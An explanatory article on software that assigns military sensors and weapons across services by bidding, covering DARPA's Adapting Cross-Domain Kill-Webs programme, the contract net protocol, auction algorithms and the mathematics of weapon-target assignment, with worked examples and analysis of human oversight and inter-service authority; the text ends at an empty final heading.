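# Bidding for military tasks: how software assigns sensors and weapons across services, and the risks

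## What it means to assign military tasks by bidding

Armed forces constantly decide which unit will do which job, such as which drone will watch a road or which battery will strike a missile launcher. Bidding is one way for software to help. A unit posts a need, units that could meet it reply with offers, and an algorithm picks among the offers. Bidding is most useful when the units belong to different services, such as an army, a navy and an air force, each with its own equipment, missions and chain of command.

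Suppose an Army unit finds an enemy missile launcher beyond the range of its own guns. An Air Force jet on patrol, a Navy ship offshore, or a Marine Corps rocket battery in the next valley could strike it. Each would need a different amount of time and have a different chance of success, and each may have other work to do. The Army unit may not know that they are there.

### How the request travels without bidding

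Command and control means the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces. The Air Land Sea Space Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for the Theater Air-Ground System* (2024), a manual that the US services share, describes how a request for air support is handled. An army unit writes the request. Staff at each level of command above the unit approve or refuse it, rank it against others and pass it on, until it reaches the air component, the headquarters that runs air operations for the whole force. Planners there issue a daily order that gives aircraft their missions for the next 24 hours. Each order takes 72 to 96 hours to plan, so at least five are in progress at any time. The Army, the Navy, the Marine Corps and the special operations forces keep liaison teams at the air operations centre to bring in their requests and explain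 their plans.

This process is too slow for a launcher that will drive off within the hour, so the manual also includes an urgent route. The unit sends an immediate request, and the air component either uses an aircraft already on the current order or diverts one from another mission. According to the manual, this aircraft "may not be the optimum resource".

The usual complaint that the present system is slow fits planned missions better than emergencies. *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (Hoehn, 2022), a report for the US Congress, contrasts the multiday process used for planned missions with future wars in which, officials argue, leaders may have hours, minutes or seconds to decide. In an emergency, the requester gets whatever was already flying, which is often a poor match for the task.

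An air request also concerns only aircraft. Other headquarters decide whether the ship or the rocket battery would do better. Land, air and maritime commanders each write their own plans, as Hoehn explains, with large staffs and few computer tools, and they often coordinate by telephone. The air commander can redirect aircraft that the services have placed in the common pool. Other aircraft appear on the daily order only so that everyone knows where they are. To redirect one of those, the air commander needs approval from the commander who owns it or from the joint force commander, who commands all the services' forces in the operation.

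The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) argues in *ACK*, its description of a programme to build a marketplace for sensors and weapons, that commanders have little or no insight into what forces outside their own domain could offer. The existing force therefore contains "latent capacity", spare capacity that can sit idle, though DARPA doesn't estimate how much. The services already share some aircraft flights. At least 36 hours before a daily order takes effect, each service with aircraft reports how many it can make available and what help it needs beyond its own means, and the air component can then allot one service's excess flights to another. This exchange of requests and offers covers only aircraft and runs at the pace of the daily order. Bidding software would run a similar exchange continuously, and would also include ships, rockets and jammers.

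### Chains, webs and the need to choose

A sensor is anything that detects or watches a target, such as a radar, a satellite or a soldier with binoculars. An effector is anything that acts on the target, such as a missile, a gun, a jammer or a cyber tool. "Shooter" is the informal word for an effector that fires. A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target through striking it to checking the result.

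Engineers have traditionally built kill chains as fixed sets of parts. *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018) quotes Dan Patt, a former deputy director of the DARPA office concerned, who called this approach "very brittle" because linking one system to another took years of engineering. His former director, Tom Burns, gave an example similar to the launcher case, in which an unmanned vehicle spots an enemy tank and passes back the coordinates, and a weapon in the rear, out of sight of the tank, destroys it. Burns said in 2018 that the interfaces to do this did not exist, even though it sounds easy.

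The alternative is a kill web, a set of possible chains that commanders assemble from whatever is available. Patt's argument for it is partly arithmetic. If any sensor can connect to any command post and any command post to any effector, then ten sensors, five command posts and ten effectors give 500 possible chains. An enemy who destroys one sensor still leaves 450. But a commander has to choose one chain, perhaps in a few minutes, and most of the parts belong to somebody else.

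Bidding is one way to make that choice. The army unit is called the requester, and the jet, the ship and the battery are called suppliers. A bid is a supplier's statement that it can do the task, with a number for how well or at what cost. Clearing is the step in which an algorithm turns the bids into an assignment. With one target and three bids, clearing can be as simple as picking the bid with the best number. It becomes a hard mathematical problem when many targets require the same weapons.

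### The American plan and the ride-hailing comparison

The US Department of Defense wants to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services. It used to call this aim Joint All-Domain Command and Control, and has since added "Combined" to the name. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the aim as connecting selected US assets across space, air, land, sea and cyberspace, and establishing connections with international partners.

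Officials have often explained the idea by comparing it to Uber. At a conference in September 2019, Preston Dunlap, then the Air Force's chief architect for the project, described an app that locates the user and possible helpers and matches "the right person to the right car", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Want to Understand MDC2?*. The Air Force hoped to do the same with aircraft, satellites, submarines and tanks. Four months later General David Goldfein, then the head of the Air Force, said that ride-hailing, by pairing a vehicle with a target (the passenger), is "actually closing a killchain", as *The Air Force is using Uber-like technology* (Roza, 2020) reported.

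The comparison with Uber conveys the speed that officials want, but it is a poor guide to bidding. As Hoehn describes it, Uber's algorithm computes the best match from positions, travel time, passenger numbers and other variables. Drivers don't submit bids. A central program can work that way when it already has the relevant facts. Bidding suits cases where only the suppliers know some of those facts, such as a launcher fault known only to the ship's crew. A free driver is also looking for a fare, whereas a warship usually already has a mission, and no fare measures how much that mission would suffer if the ship were diverted.

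The plan also falls well short of that picture. GAO (2025) found that six years in, the services were pursuing their projects "largely in isolation" and without clear goals. The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026) still calls the plan a cornerstone of the US vision for forces that can work together.

### The contract net

The bidding method is much older. Reid Smith, a researcher at a Canadian defence laboratory, described it in *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) as a way for computers on a network to share out work without a central controller. Later work still uses his version. His laboratory and the Advanced Research Projects Agency, today's DARPA, each paid for part of the research.

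Smith called the computer that needs a task done the manager and the computer that does it the contractor. These roles apply to only one task. Any computer can take either role, and a contractor can split its task into pieces and become the manager for those. Smith's worked example, which he ran as a simulation, is a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic across a wide area. The table shows the example's four steps alongside the launcher case.

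| Step | Smith's simulated sensor network | The launcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announce | A computer without sensors broadcasts the task (supply signal data), who may bid (computers with a sensor, in area A), what a bid must contain (position, and the name and type of each sensor) and a deadline | The army unit posts the target, its position, the effect it needs and the time by which it needs it |
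| Bid | A sensor computer replies with its position and a list of its three sensors | The jet, the ship and the battery each reply with a time to strike and an estimated chance of success |
| Award | The manager picks a set of bidders that covers the area with a good mix of sensors, and takes two of this bidder's three | The algorithm gives the task to the battery |
| Report | The contractor sends back its results | The battery reports that it has fired, and a drone checks the damage |

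Managers and bidders choose each other. A sensor computer ranks announcements by distance and bids to the nearest manager, since a short link is less likely to fail. The manager selects bids based on coverage instead. Smith considered it a strength that the two sides could apply different standards and still reach an agreement.

Some of Smith's smaller design choices would matter a great deal with weapons. Bids are binding, and a computer can have several outstanding, so it may win two tasks at once and have to queue them. Smith saw that an urgent task could then wait behind a trivial one, and he left open when a new task should interrupt an old one. A manager that receives no bids can ask the other computers for an immediate reply, which shows whether they are busy, are ineligible or have ranked the task too low. The manager can then wait or loosen its conditions. If a contractor fails,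 the manager can detect this and announce the task again.

In a war, a contractor that wins a task may be destroyed before completing it. *Negotiation Protocol Comparison for Task Allocation in Highly Dynamic Environments*, by the Australian defence scientists Noack, Marsh and Shekh, compares the contract net with several variants in a simulation of two opposing teams whose members can run out of fuel or be shot down.

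What the protocol does not settle is the number in the bid. Vidal, in *Contract Net Task Allocation*, notes this gap and gives a simple way to fill it, which is to bid the marginal cost:

marginal cost = cost of (current tasks + new task) − cost of current tasks

Suppose the jet's patrol scores 10 on a combined measure of fuel and risk, and the patrol plus the strike would score 16. The jet bids the difference, 6. The battery has nothing else to do, and firing would score 4, so it bids 4 and wins with the lower bid. The ship's bid is harder to calculate because the ship is guarding a convoy, and the bid depends on how bad it would be to leave the convoy uncovered for ten minutes. Someone has to put a number on that for the formula, and the people best placed to do so are in the Navy.

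### Two things called an auction

Engineers use "auction" for two rather different things, and the ship's bid falls between them.

One kind of bidding is a calculation among cooperating machines. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) treats the contract net as a method for solving problems cooperatively. The same designers typically write the rules for every bidder. If the system uses prices, a price rises when several bidders compete for the same thing, which steers some of them elsewhere, but no money changes hands. No bidder gains by misstating its costs, so a wrong bid comes from a bad estimate or a bug.

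The other kind of bidding is a market among parties with their own interests. A bidder may overstate its cost to escape a task or understate it to win one. The designer therefore can't simply trust the bids, and has to find a rule under which bidders do best by being honest, or a way to check what they report.

Military systems mix the two. The jet, the ship and the battery fight on the same side, under the same joint force commander, and none of them profits from winning a bid. Yet each also answers to a headquarters with its own missions. DARPA lists this among the main obstacles to its marketplace, because each domain has its own authorities and tasks, which makes it hard to weigh the value of helping another domain against the loss to its own work. Smith had identified the root of the difficulty in a footnote, where he wrote that ranking tasks by a single priority number assumes that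 everyone agrees on what is important and that importance fits on one scale. If the ship's officers put a very high penalty on leaving the convoy, nobody can tell from that number alone whether they are right or are protecting their own mission over a more important one.

### How much the software decides

An algorithm's choice of winner can carry more or less authority, and it helps to separate three degrees of delegation.

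At the lowest degree of automation, software lists options and a person picks one. DARPA officials presented their marketplace this way in 2020, saying that an available asset "raises its hand" and a soldier or sailor chooses from the list (C4ISRNET, 2020). At the middle degree, software recommends one option. Hoehn describes the wider Pentagon plan this way, with algorithms that identify targets and then recommend the optimal weapon. At both of these degrees, software is a decision aid because a person still chooses, though a person who receives one recommendation has less to compare. At the highest degree, software makes the assignment, and it stands unless somebody stops it. The contract net goes further because its awards take effect without anyone's approval, which is unremarkable when the task is to process signals.

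A single system can combine these degrees of delegation. In the demonstration Goldfein described in 2020, a satellite detected an enemy ship and passed the information to a surveillance asset, which produced coordinates precise enough for targeting and an identification with 90 per cent confidence. A commander on a Navy cruiser received these along with a list of ways to deal with the ship. This was the lowest degree of delegation for the choice of weapon. But Goldfein said the commander was the first human in the loop, which means no person had approved the hand-over from one sensor to the next or reviewed the identification before it reached the cruiser.

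## DARPA's marketplace for sensors and weapons

The clearest public case of bidding across services is a DARPA research programme, Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (ACK). DARPA says the programme aims to build a decision aid that helps a commander find and choose sensors, effectors and supporting units owned by different services and operating in different domains, such as space, the air, the sea surface or cyberspace. The researchers adapted commercial e-commerce software for what DARPA calls a "Capability Marketplace".

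Craig Lawrence, a DARPA programme manager, previewed the idea at a conference in 2018. "I'd like to discover capability in any domain that exists," he said, as HSToday reported. He wanted to do this without a central controller, either during planning or in real time. DARPA opened the competition for contractors on 20 July 2018 and closed it on 28 September. HigherGov's *Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-webs (ACK)* (2018) lists three updates in between, the last of which added more answers to questions about the solicitation.

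### A request, step by step

DARPA describes the parts of the marketplace in general terms. In the launcher case they would fit together roughly like this:

1. The army unit posts the effect it needs, which is that the launcher at these coordinates must be unable to fire within 40 minutes. It doesn't ask for an aircraft or a rocket.
2. The request goes to "virtual liaisons", programs that each represent a supplier in the marketplace. They do a job similar to that of the liaison teams that the services keep at the air operations centre.
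3. Each liaison with something suitable returns an offer. The battery's might be "launcher destroyed, 8 minutes, 80 per cent".
4. The software joins the offers into complete kill chains and ranks them.
5. A commander picks one, and the software sends the tasks to the units concerned.

The fourth step involves more than sorting weapons. A launcher can drive away, so a strike also needs a sensor to follow it and perhaps a radio relay to pass on its position. Patt's count of 500 possible chains assumed that every part could work with every other.

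Often they can't, and then the best weapon may not belong to the best chain. Suppose the ship's missile hits 95 per cent of the time when it has good coordinates, and the battery's rocket 80 per cent. The ship can take coordinates only from a satellite, which has a 60 per cent chance of still having the launcher in view. A drone with a 90 per cent chance can supply the battery. If the two parts of each chain fail independently, the chances multiply:

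ship and satellite: 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57

battery and drone: 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

The battery wins with the weaker weapon. If the enemy then shoots down the drone, the software can repeat the comparison without it. DARPA expects such quick substitution to make a force harder to disable, and expects the marketplace to move work from overloaded units to idle ones.

Accounts differ on how good the chosen option has to be. DARPA writes of selecting the "best" option, but Tim Grayson, then director of the DARPA office in charge, spoke in June 2020 of finding a "good enough" one, according to C4ISRNET. Grayson's standard seems more realistic for a target that may leave within the hour.

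### Offers that hide the method

A supplier in this marketplace offers an effect and can keep its method secret. DARPA presents this as a way to protect sensitive capabilities. Suppose a cyber unit can break into the launcher's radio link. Its liaison could offer "launcher cut off from its headquarters, 10 minutes, 70 per cent" without revealing anything about the flaw the unit would exploit. The army unit could then benefit from a tool that its officers are not cleared to know about.

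Grayson described the requester's attitude: "How you get there, how you're going to do it, don't care." That attitude is reasonable for many tasks. For example, an infantry officer who asks for a bridge to be destroyed rarely needs to know which fuse the bomb has.

But some facts about the method matter to the requester. Suppose the commander doubts the cyber unit's 70 per cent and accepts another secret offer, also at 70 per cent, as a backup. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91 per cent. If both depend on the same satellite, and its loss is the main reason that either would fail, the chance stays close to 70 per cent. The offers alone don't show the commander which case applies. The commander could likewise miss that a jammer would also silence the army unit's own radios. Either the offer has to include such side effects and shared dependencies,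 or a program or person with access to the methods has to check for them. Secrecy also makes it harder to determine who is responsible for an effect that a commander ordered without knowing the means.

### The three problems DARPA named

DARPA gave three reasons why commanders could not already do this, the most basic being their lack of insight into other domains. BAE Systems, the defence company that won a contract to build the software, similarly said that operators check what is available and coordinate its use manually (Defence Online, 2019). A virtual liaison could replace many of the calls and messages this involves, provided that someone or something keeps its information current. If it still listed two rockets after the battery had fired them, it would be less useful than a telephone call.

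The lack of a common measure of value across domains is a harder problem. Online shops mostly avoid it because their prices are in money, which a seller can spend on anything. Military bids have no such unit. Suppose the lower bid wins, and on a shared scale the ship would bid 5 points for a strike and the jet 6. If the ship's staff use a scale that is twice as large, their bid arrives as 10 and the jet gets the task, even though both staffs bid honestly and the software compared the numbers correctly. Someone with authority over both services would have to set a common scale.

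DARPA's remaining problem was how to help commanders quickly compare many possible chains drawn from several domains. Comparing them reliably requires a common measure of value. Without one, software can still rank thousands of chains in a second, but the rankings may be consistently biased.

### What remained under study

One of DARPA's open questions is what the "bid and offer language" should let requesters and suppliers express. The simplest language can express only a time and a chance of success. The ship's crew might need to add conditions, such as "we can strike the launcher or stay with the convoy, but not both" or "we can strike if another ship takes our place". If the language can't express these conditions, the crew must refuse the task or make an offer that misrepresents their position.

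A richer language can also mean more bids to send and process. If there are 20 tasks and a supplier may bid on any combination of them, it has 2²⁰ − 1 possible bids, or just over a million. No supplier would send them all, but the number helps explain why DARPA was also measuring how much processing and bandwidth each technical approach required. Units at war may have to share a weak or jammed radio link. Suppliers can also offer bandwidth itself. Grayson gave the example of an asset with enough spare bandwidth to meet a fighter's immediate need.

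The researchers were also looking for limits on the size of the marketplace, in both the absolute and the relative numbers of requesters, suppliers and constraints. The ratio matters because a design that is good at rationing three batteries among a hundred requesters may be bad at matching three requesters with a hundred suppliers, which is mostly a sorting problem.

The planning horizon, or how far ahead the software plans, was also undecided. Suppose the battery has two rockets left and no resupply until tomorrow. If the software plans only an hour ahead, it will assign a low value to keeping the rockets and fire them at the launcher. If it plans a day ahead, it may save them for a more dangerous target that intelligence officers expect tonight, though that target may never appear. The same battery's bids could therefore differ widely depending on a setting that neither its crew nor the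 requester chose.

### The software that BAE Systems built

BAE Systems announced its contract in December 2019, more than a year after the competition closed. It developed its software, the Multi-domain Adaptive Request Service, with Carnegie Mellon University. Munoz reported in *DARPA awards BAE Systems development deal for AI-enhanced battle management tools* that Phase 1 would last 12 months and cost about $3.1 million. The software was to find available assets in any domain, estimate the costs and benefits of using each, and display the options. According to Shephard Media's *BAE Systems awarded DARPA ACK contract*, operators would explore those options through a visual interface.

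On 31 August 2021, BAE Systems announced a $6.5 million Phase 2 contract and named Uncharted Software as a third partner in the Phase 1 work. In the Phase 1 demonstration, held during a live exercise, the software used information feeds to track tasks already in a plan, then generated ways to change the plan to fit in new ones. BAE Systems reported that the software needed only fractions of a second to add each target to a plan with hundreds of missions.

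That is fast enough for almost any use, and far faster than the days planners take to produce a daily air order. But this comparison overstates the software's advantage, because the planners build a whole day of flights from the start, while the software inserts tasks into an existing plan. The software's figure also covers only computation, not the time for a report of the launcher to arrive, for a commander to read the options and for the ship's captain to agree to leave the convoy.

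Inserting a task is closely related to bidding, because a program that can do it can also calculate the marginal cost that Vidal proposed as a bid. But BAE publicly reported testing only the repair of a plan, and its announcements describe no bids or auction. One central program with access to every feed could do everything they mention. The evidence that ACK was a bidding system comes from DARPA's description of the marketplace and from Grayson, who said that it used online auction technology.

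### The demonstration of 2020

ACK had already appeared in a larger event, the Air Force's demonstration of its Advanced Battle Management System from 31 August to 4 September 2020. The system is the Air Force's part of the Pentagon's plan to connect all the services. DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) describes attacks that involved live aircraft, ships and air defence batteries. In ACK's part of the scenario, an air commander faced incoming cruise missiles and had to decide quickly how to stop them.

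The software analysed thousands of options, then recommended the assets for the kill chain and what Colonel Dan Javorsek, the ACK programme manager, called the best command-and-control "play". Once the play was selected, the software sent it to an Air Force command application and a ground-based fire control system. Automated messages then went out over Link 16, a military radio data link, to scramble fighters and intercept the missiles.

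This gave the software more influence than it would have had by only listing available assets, as Grayson had described in June. The commander still made the selection, but relied on the software's ranking to eliminate other options beforehand. After that one decision, machines passed the order on.

STITCHES, another DARPA product, made those hand-overs possible. It is a set of software tools that generates code to connect systems that were never designed to exchange data, without requiring a common standard or new hardware. Tom Burns had said in 2018 that such interfaces did not exist, so a working connection between old and new equipment was progress, regardless of the quality of ACK's recommendations.

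Air defence was probably a favourable case for the marketplace. When cruise missiles are on their way, every service wants them stopped, and few officers would argue for keeping a fighter on a routine patrol. The scenario tested whether software could compare options quickly better than it tested whether the Navy and the Army could agree on what would be lost by diverting a ship.

The two demonstrations produced few public measurements:

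| | Air Force demonstration, 2020 | BAE Systems' Phase 1 demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Choose a response to cruise missiles | Fit new targets into an existing plan |
| Published scale | "Thousands" of options | Hundreds of missions |
| Published speed | None | Fractions of a second per added target |
| Published success rate | None | None |
| Published comparison with human planners | None | None |

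Both accounts come from organisations with a stake in the programme, DARPA as its sponsor and BAE as a contractor. DARPA doesn't name the company whose software ran in the Air Force event, and BAE doesn't name the exercise in which it demonstrated its software. The two accounts may describe the same demonstration, since the dates would allow it.

The most important omission is a comparison with human planners. A commander with a radio and an experienced staff might have sent the same fighters. To show that the marketplace helps, DARPA would need to give the same problems to staff with and without the software, then compare how many missiles each group stopped and which other missions it gave up to do so.

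Lisa Sanders, then the director of science and technology at Special Operations Command, had an interest in using ACK and said it could help troops reach a decision "that their brain wouldn't have come up with on its own". Finding such options is useful, but they are also the ones that the person approving them has the least experience to judge.

### What ACK left to other programmes

ACK deliberately did not plan how a jet or missile would reach its target. The route might cross another country's airspace or, in the launcher case, the area the Air Force jet is patrolling. Grayson said a separate programme, Air Space Total Awareness for Rapid Tactical Execution (ASTARTE), would use artificial intelligence to "clear that lane".

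Splitting the work this way makes each problem smaller, but the two answers affect each other. Suppose the battery offers to hit the launcher in 4 minutes and the jet in 12, so the marketplace picks the battery. If clearing the airspace for the rocket then takes 10 minutes, the strike happens after 14 minutes, and the jet would have been faster. The marketplace therefore needs an estimate of the clearance time before it ranks the offers, or a way to reopen the choice when that estimate turns out wrong.

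Software also can't give commanders the authority to use another service's equipment. DARPA designed ACK to help commanders choose assets "within and across organizational boundaries", but an offer from the ship is useful only if its commanders will honour it. They could approve each request as it arrives, but that would use up much of the time the software saves. Or they could agree in advance that the liaison may commit the ship under certain conditions, but those conditions would have to cover situations they haven't seen.

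### Mosaic Warfare and the problem of buying it

DARPA presented ACK and STITCHES as parts of a larger strategy, Mosaic Warfare. Military & Aerospace Electronics describes the aim as combining individual platforms into a larger force, like tiles in a mosaic. Instead of a few complex aircraft and ships that each do many jobs, commanders would have many simpler and more varied units, which they would combine shortly before or during a mission. A marketplace is one way to choose which units to combine.

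DARPA asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, what it would take to acquire such a force. In *Acquiring a Mosaic Force*, Predd, Schmid and colleagues (2021) ran a policy game in which players had to develop and field one. The players first worked under the Pentagon's existing rules for setting requirements, allocating money and overseeing purchases. They then worked under an alternative that gave some of those powers to a new central office. The services, the regional and functional commands and the Office of the Secretary of Defense still had to approve a capability before it went into use.

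No existing rule forbade a Mosaic force, and the Pentagon can already field single systems quickly. But it does so mostly by making exceptions to its normal process, and Predd and colleagues doubted that exceptions could become the routine way to equip an entire force. Even if the Pentagon could afford all the separate pieces, acquiring them would probably be too slow for the pace DARPA had in mind.

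The central office let players make divisive decisions that the concept needed in order to grow, and the approval requirement gave them a reason to settle their competing interests. But the office also created new boundaries between organisations, and new equipment could arrive faster than units could fit it into their training, maintenance and plans. The researchers concluded that there was probably no best arrangement, only a choice of trade-offs. They recommended further experiments with governance and a simulation of the whole acquisition pipeline to find its bottlenecks.

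A game like this shows how informed people respond to a set of rules, which is weaker evidence than a record of real purchases. Its findings also apply more to Mosaic Warfare than to ACK, because ACK was meant to use spare capacity in existing forces. But both need someone who can settle disagreements between the services, whether they are buying equipment or lending it.

### What became of ACK

According to Shephard Media's *BAE Systems continues ACK work*, Phase 2 was to expand the software as a step towards a full-scale demonstration in a realistic setting that would conclude ACK. The Phase 2 award, in August 2021, appears to be the programme's last public milestone. DARPA still describes the research in the present tense, with its benefits conditional on success, and reports no final demonstration or transfer to a military service. The public record doesn't show whether the programme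 ended quietly, continued in secret or passed its methods to other projects.

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) divides the $99.5 million requested for Joint Warfare Systems in fiscal year 2020 among seven programmes, but ACK isn't one of them. BAE announced its first ACK contract during that fiscal year, so the money presumably came from another part of the budget. The document is clearer about the future of STITCHES, which DARPA planned to hand to several partners in the services during 2020.

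DARPA continued to fund related work. Joint All-Domain Warfighting Software (JAWS) was also meant to coordinate kill webs across air, land, sea and cyberspace. The defence company Raytheon won a first JAWS contract in January 2021, and Shephard Media's *Raytheon continues JAWS work for DARPA to coordinate kill webs* put its total value at $29.03 million after an extension in 2022, compared with $9.6 million for BAE's two ACK awards. The work was due to finish by October 2023. JAWS is a plausible successor to ACK because its purpose is similar, but that isn't evidence that Raytheon used ACK's marketplace or code. Another programme, Mission-Integrated Network Control, covered communications, with software to manage networks that can repair themselves and support kill webs under attack.

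In April 2023, nearly five years after the ACK solicitation, DARPA's Adaptive Capabilities Office was still asking for help with the basic methods. In a notice in SAM Daily (2023), the office proposed to develop architectures for kill webs through "a coherent campaign of study and analysis", with modelling and simulation.

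## How bids decide which weapon goes to which target

The public announcements about ACK don't explain how its software ranked options, but the mathematics for doing so is public, and much of it is decades old. The easiest version of the problem matches weapons and targets one to one. It becomes much harder when several weapons may fire at the same target, and harder still when firing now leaves fewer weapons for later.

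### One weapon per target

Suppose the jet, the ship and the battery face three targets: a launcher worth 10 points, a radar worth 10 and a fuel depot worth 5. Multiplying a target's value by a unit's chance of destroying it gives the value that the unit can expect to destroy:

| | Launcher | Radar | Depot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jet | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Ship | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Battery | 5 | 5 | 4 |

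The jet is the best weapon against the launcher, but the total is higher if it goes to the radar instead. With the jet on the launcher, the ship on the radar and the battery on the depot, the total is 15. Swapping the jet and the ship raises it to 18.

Bertsekas (2023), in *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions*, explains how bidding can find the better plan, using a method he first proposed in 1979. Every target starts with a price of zero. A bidder without a target subtracts each target's price from its value to get a profit, and bids for the target with the highest profit. It raises that target's price by its advantage over the second-best profit, plus a small amount called ε (epsilon). The bidder then holds the target, and any previous holder has to bid again. With ε set at 0.25, this auction takes four bids:

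| Bidder | Profit on launcher, radar, depot | Target | Price rise | New price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jet | 8, 7, 2 | Launcher | 1 + 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Ship | 5.75, 3, 1 | Launcher | 2.75 + 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Jet | 3.75, 7, 2 | Radar | 3.25 + 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Battery | 0.75, 1.5, 4 | Depot | 2.5 + 0.25 | 2.75 |

The ship wins the bidding for the launcher, although the jet is better at destroying it, because the ship's second choice of target is poor. Each bidder raises its bid according to how much it would lose by taking its second choice. The bids only guide the assignment, and no money changes hands.

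Without ε, the auction might never end. Bertsekas gives an example in which three bidders place the same value on two targets and none on a third. The bidder left without a good target takes one from another bidder, but its two best options are equally good, so its bid doesn't raise the price. The displaced bidder then does the same, and the swapping continues forever. With ε, each bid slightly raises the price of a good target, until a bidder prefers the worthless one.

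Adding ε can leave the total value slightly below the best possible. When the auction ends, each bidder's profit is within ε of the best it could get at the final prices. Any other complete assignment would involve the same targets at the same prices, so it could raise the total by at most ε per bidder, or nε for n bidders. If all the values are whole numbers and nε is less than 1, the result must be the best, because two different whole-number totals differ by at least 1. Here nε is 0.75, so no assignment has a total above 18.

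A smaller ε gives a more accurate result but can take much longer. In the example with two good targets, the number of bids is roughly the value of a good target divided by ε. If the good targets are worth 10 and ε is 0.01, the software needs about 1,000 bids to place three weapons. Bertsekas calls this a price war. The usual remedy is to run the auction with a large ε first, then use the resulting prices to start another run with a smaller ε. Old prices also help when the problem has changed only a little, as when one new target appears. The method still works when bidders calculate at different times on different computers, so it suits systems without a central auctioneer.

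Bertsekas also proposes letting the competing bidders raise the prices together in one jump. He notes that in a real auction, the bidder left with the worthless object may need compensation, but he sets this aside because his aim is fast computation. The armed services would find the problem harder to ignore if the software kept giving one of them the depot.

### Several weapons on one target

A commander who badly wants the launcher destroyed may send two weapons. What the ship can add then depends on whether the jet is also firing, so the fixed values in the first table no longer work. The weapon-target assignment problem allows for this. In its basic form, the aim is to minimise the target value expected to survive. Some versions also count the cost of the weapons, and the software then looks for the assignment that minimises

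Σⱼ wⱼ ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ + Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ xᵢⱼ

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| i and j | A type of weapon and a target |
| wⱼ | The value of target j |
| pᵢⱼ | The kill probability, or chance that one weapon of type i destroys target j |
| xᵢⱼ | The number of weapons of type i sent to target j, which the software has to choose |
| cᵢ | The cost of using one weapon of type i |
| Σ and ∏ | Add up, and multiply together |

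The chance that a single weapon fails is 1 − p. Multiplying these chances for all the weapons sent to a target gives the chance that the target survives, and multiplying that by w, the target's value, gives the value expected to survive. The second part of the formula, which the basic form leaves out, adds up the cost of the weapons. The software can't assign more weapons of any type than the force has.

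The second weapon adds less than the first because it matters only if the first one fails. Suppose each rocket has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a launcher worth 10 points. The first rocket is expected to remove 8 points, the second 1.6 and the third 0.32. If the formula subtracts 0.5 points for each rocket used, firing two and keeping the third gives the highest score. This calculation assumes that the rockets succeed or fail independently, unlike the two secret offers that relied on one satellite.

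Minimising a sum can leave one target almost untouched because the weapons reduce the sum more elsewhere. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, notes that some targets must be hit with near certainty, and limits each such target's chance of survival. He also describes a way to avoid converting weapon costs into target points, in which the software caps total spending on weapons and solves the problem again for different caps. A commander could then see how much extra damage each increase in spending would buy.

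### When the highest bid gives the wrong answer

Under this formula, a natural bid is the weapon's marginal return, the expected value it would remove given the weapons already assigned. The software accepts the highest bid, updates the targets' chances of survival and collects new bids. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) uses such bids in a version that needs no central computer.

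This rule finds the best assignment if all the weapons are identical and have no other use. The rockets are then interchangeable, and each extra one on a target adds less than the one before, so taking the largest gain each time never rules out a better plan. *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I* (Hosein and Athans, 1990) proves a general result that covers this case.

Weapons from different services are rarely identical. Suppose three weapons cost nothing to use and have these kill probabilities:

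| Weapon | Target 1 (worth 10) | Target 2 (worth 6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A makes the highest first bid, with a marginal return of 8 on target 1. That leaves 2 points expected to survive there, so B could now remove only 1.2 points from target 1 but 3 from target 2, and it goes to target 2. C could then remove 1.0 from target 1 or 0.6 from target 2, so it joins A on target 1. This leaves 1.0 point expected to survive on target 1 and 3.0 on target 2, a total of 4.0.

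The best assignment sends A to target 2, and B and C to target 1, which leaves 3.8. B and C together have an 80 per cent chance of destroying target 1, the same as A alone. That frees A for target 2, where it is better than B. The rule did not produce this assignment because it assigned A in the first round, before it could account for the combined effect of B and C.

Changing one weapon at a time can't repair the mistake:

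| Change to the first assignment | Target 1 surviving | Target 2 surviving | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Move A to target 2 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Move B to target 1 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Move C to target 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Swap A and B | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

Moving any one weapon from the first assignment makes the result worse, so a system that evaluates each weapon's next move separately would stop at 4.0, short of the best assignment. Software can also test swaps, and 100 weapons form only 4,950 pairs. But some improvements require moving three or more weapons at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A small error in the estimates could also change which assignment is better. If A's chance against target 2 were 0.65 instead of 0.7, the first assignment would be better.

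In missile defence, returns can rise instead of shrinking as weapons are added. Suppose two missiles are heading for an air base, and either would destroy it. One interceptor with an 80 per cent kill probability adds nothing on its own, because the other missile would still hit. Aiming a second, similar interceptor at the other missile raises the base's chance of survival from zero to 64 per cent. If each interceptor bids its own marginal return, the first bid is zero and the base may get no defence.

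Hosein and Athans therefore distinguish between valuing the incoming missiles and valuing the places they threaten. The second approach requires the defender to know where each missile is heading, and it can mean abandoning some places to save others. In one example from their paper *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, ten missiles are heading for each of ten equally valuable sites, and the defender has 200 interceptors. Sending two interceptors at every missile would save 4.7 sites on average. Their method leaves three sites undefended and saves 5.3, and they calculate that no plan could save more than 5.36. The places they consider defending include population centres, so the same method could leave a town undefended.

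### How hard it is to find the best assignment

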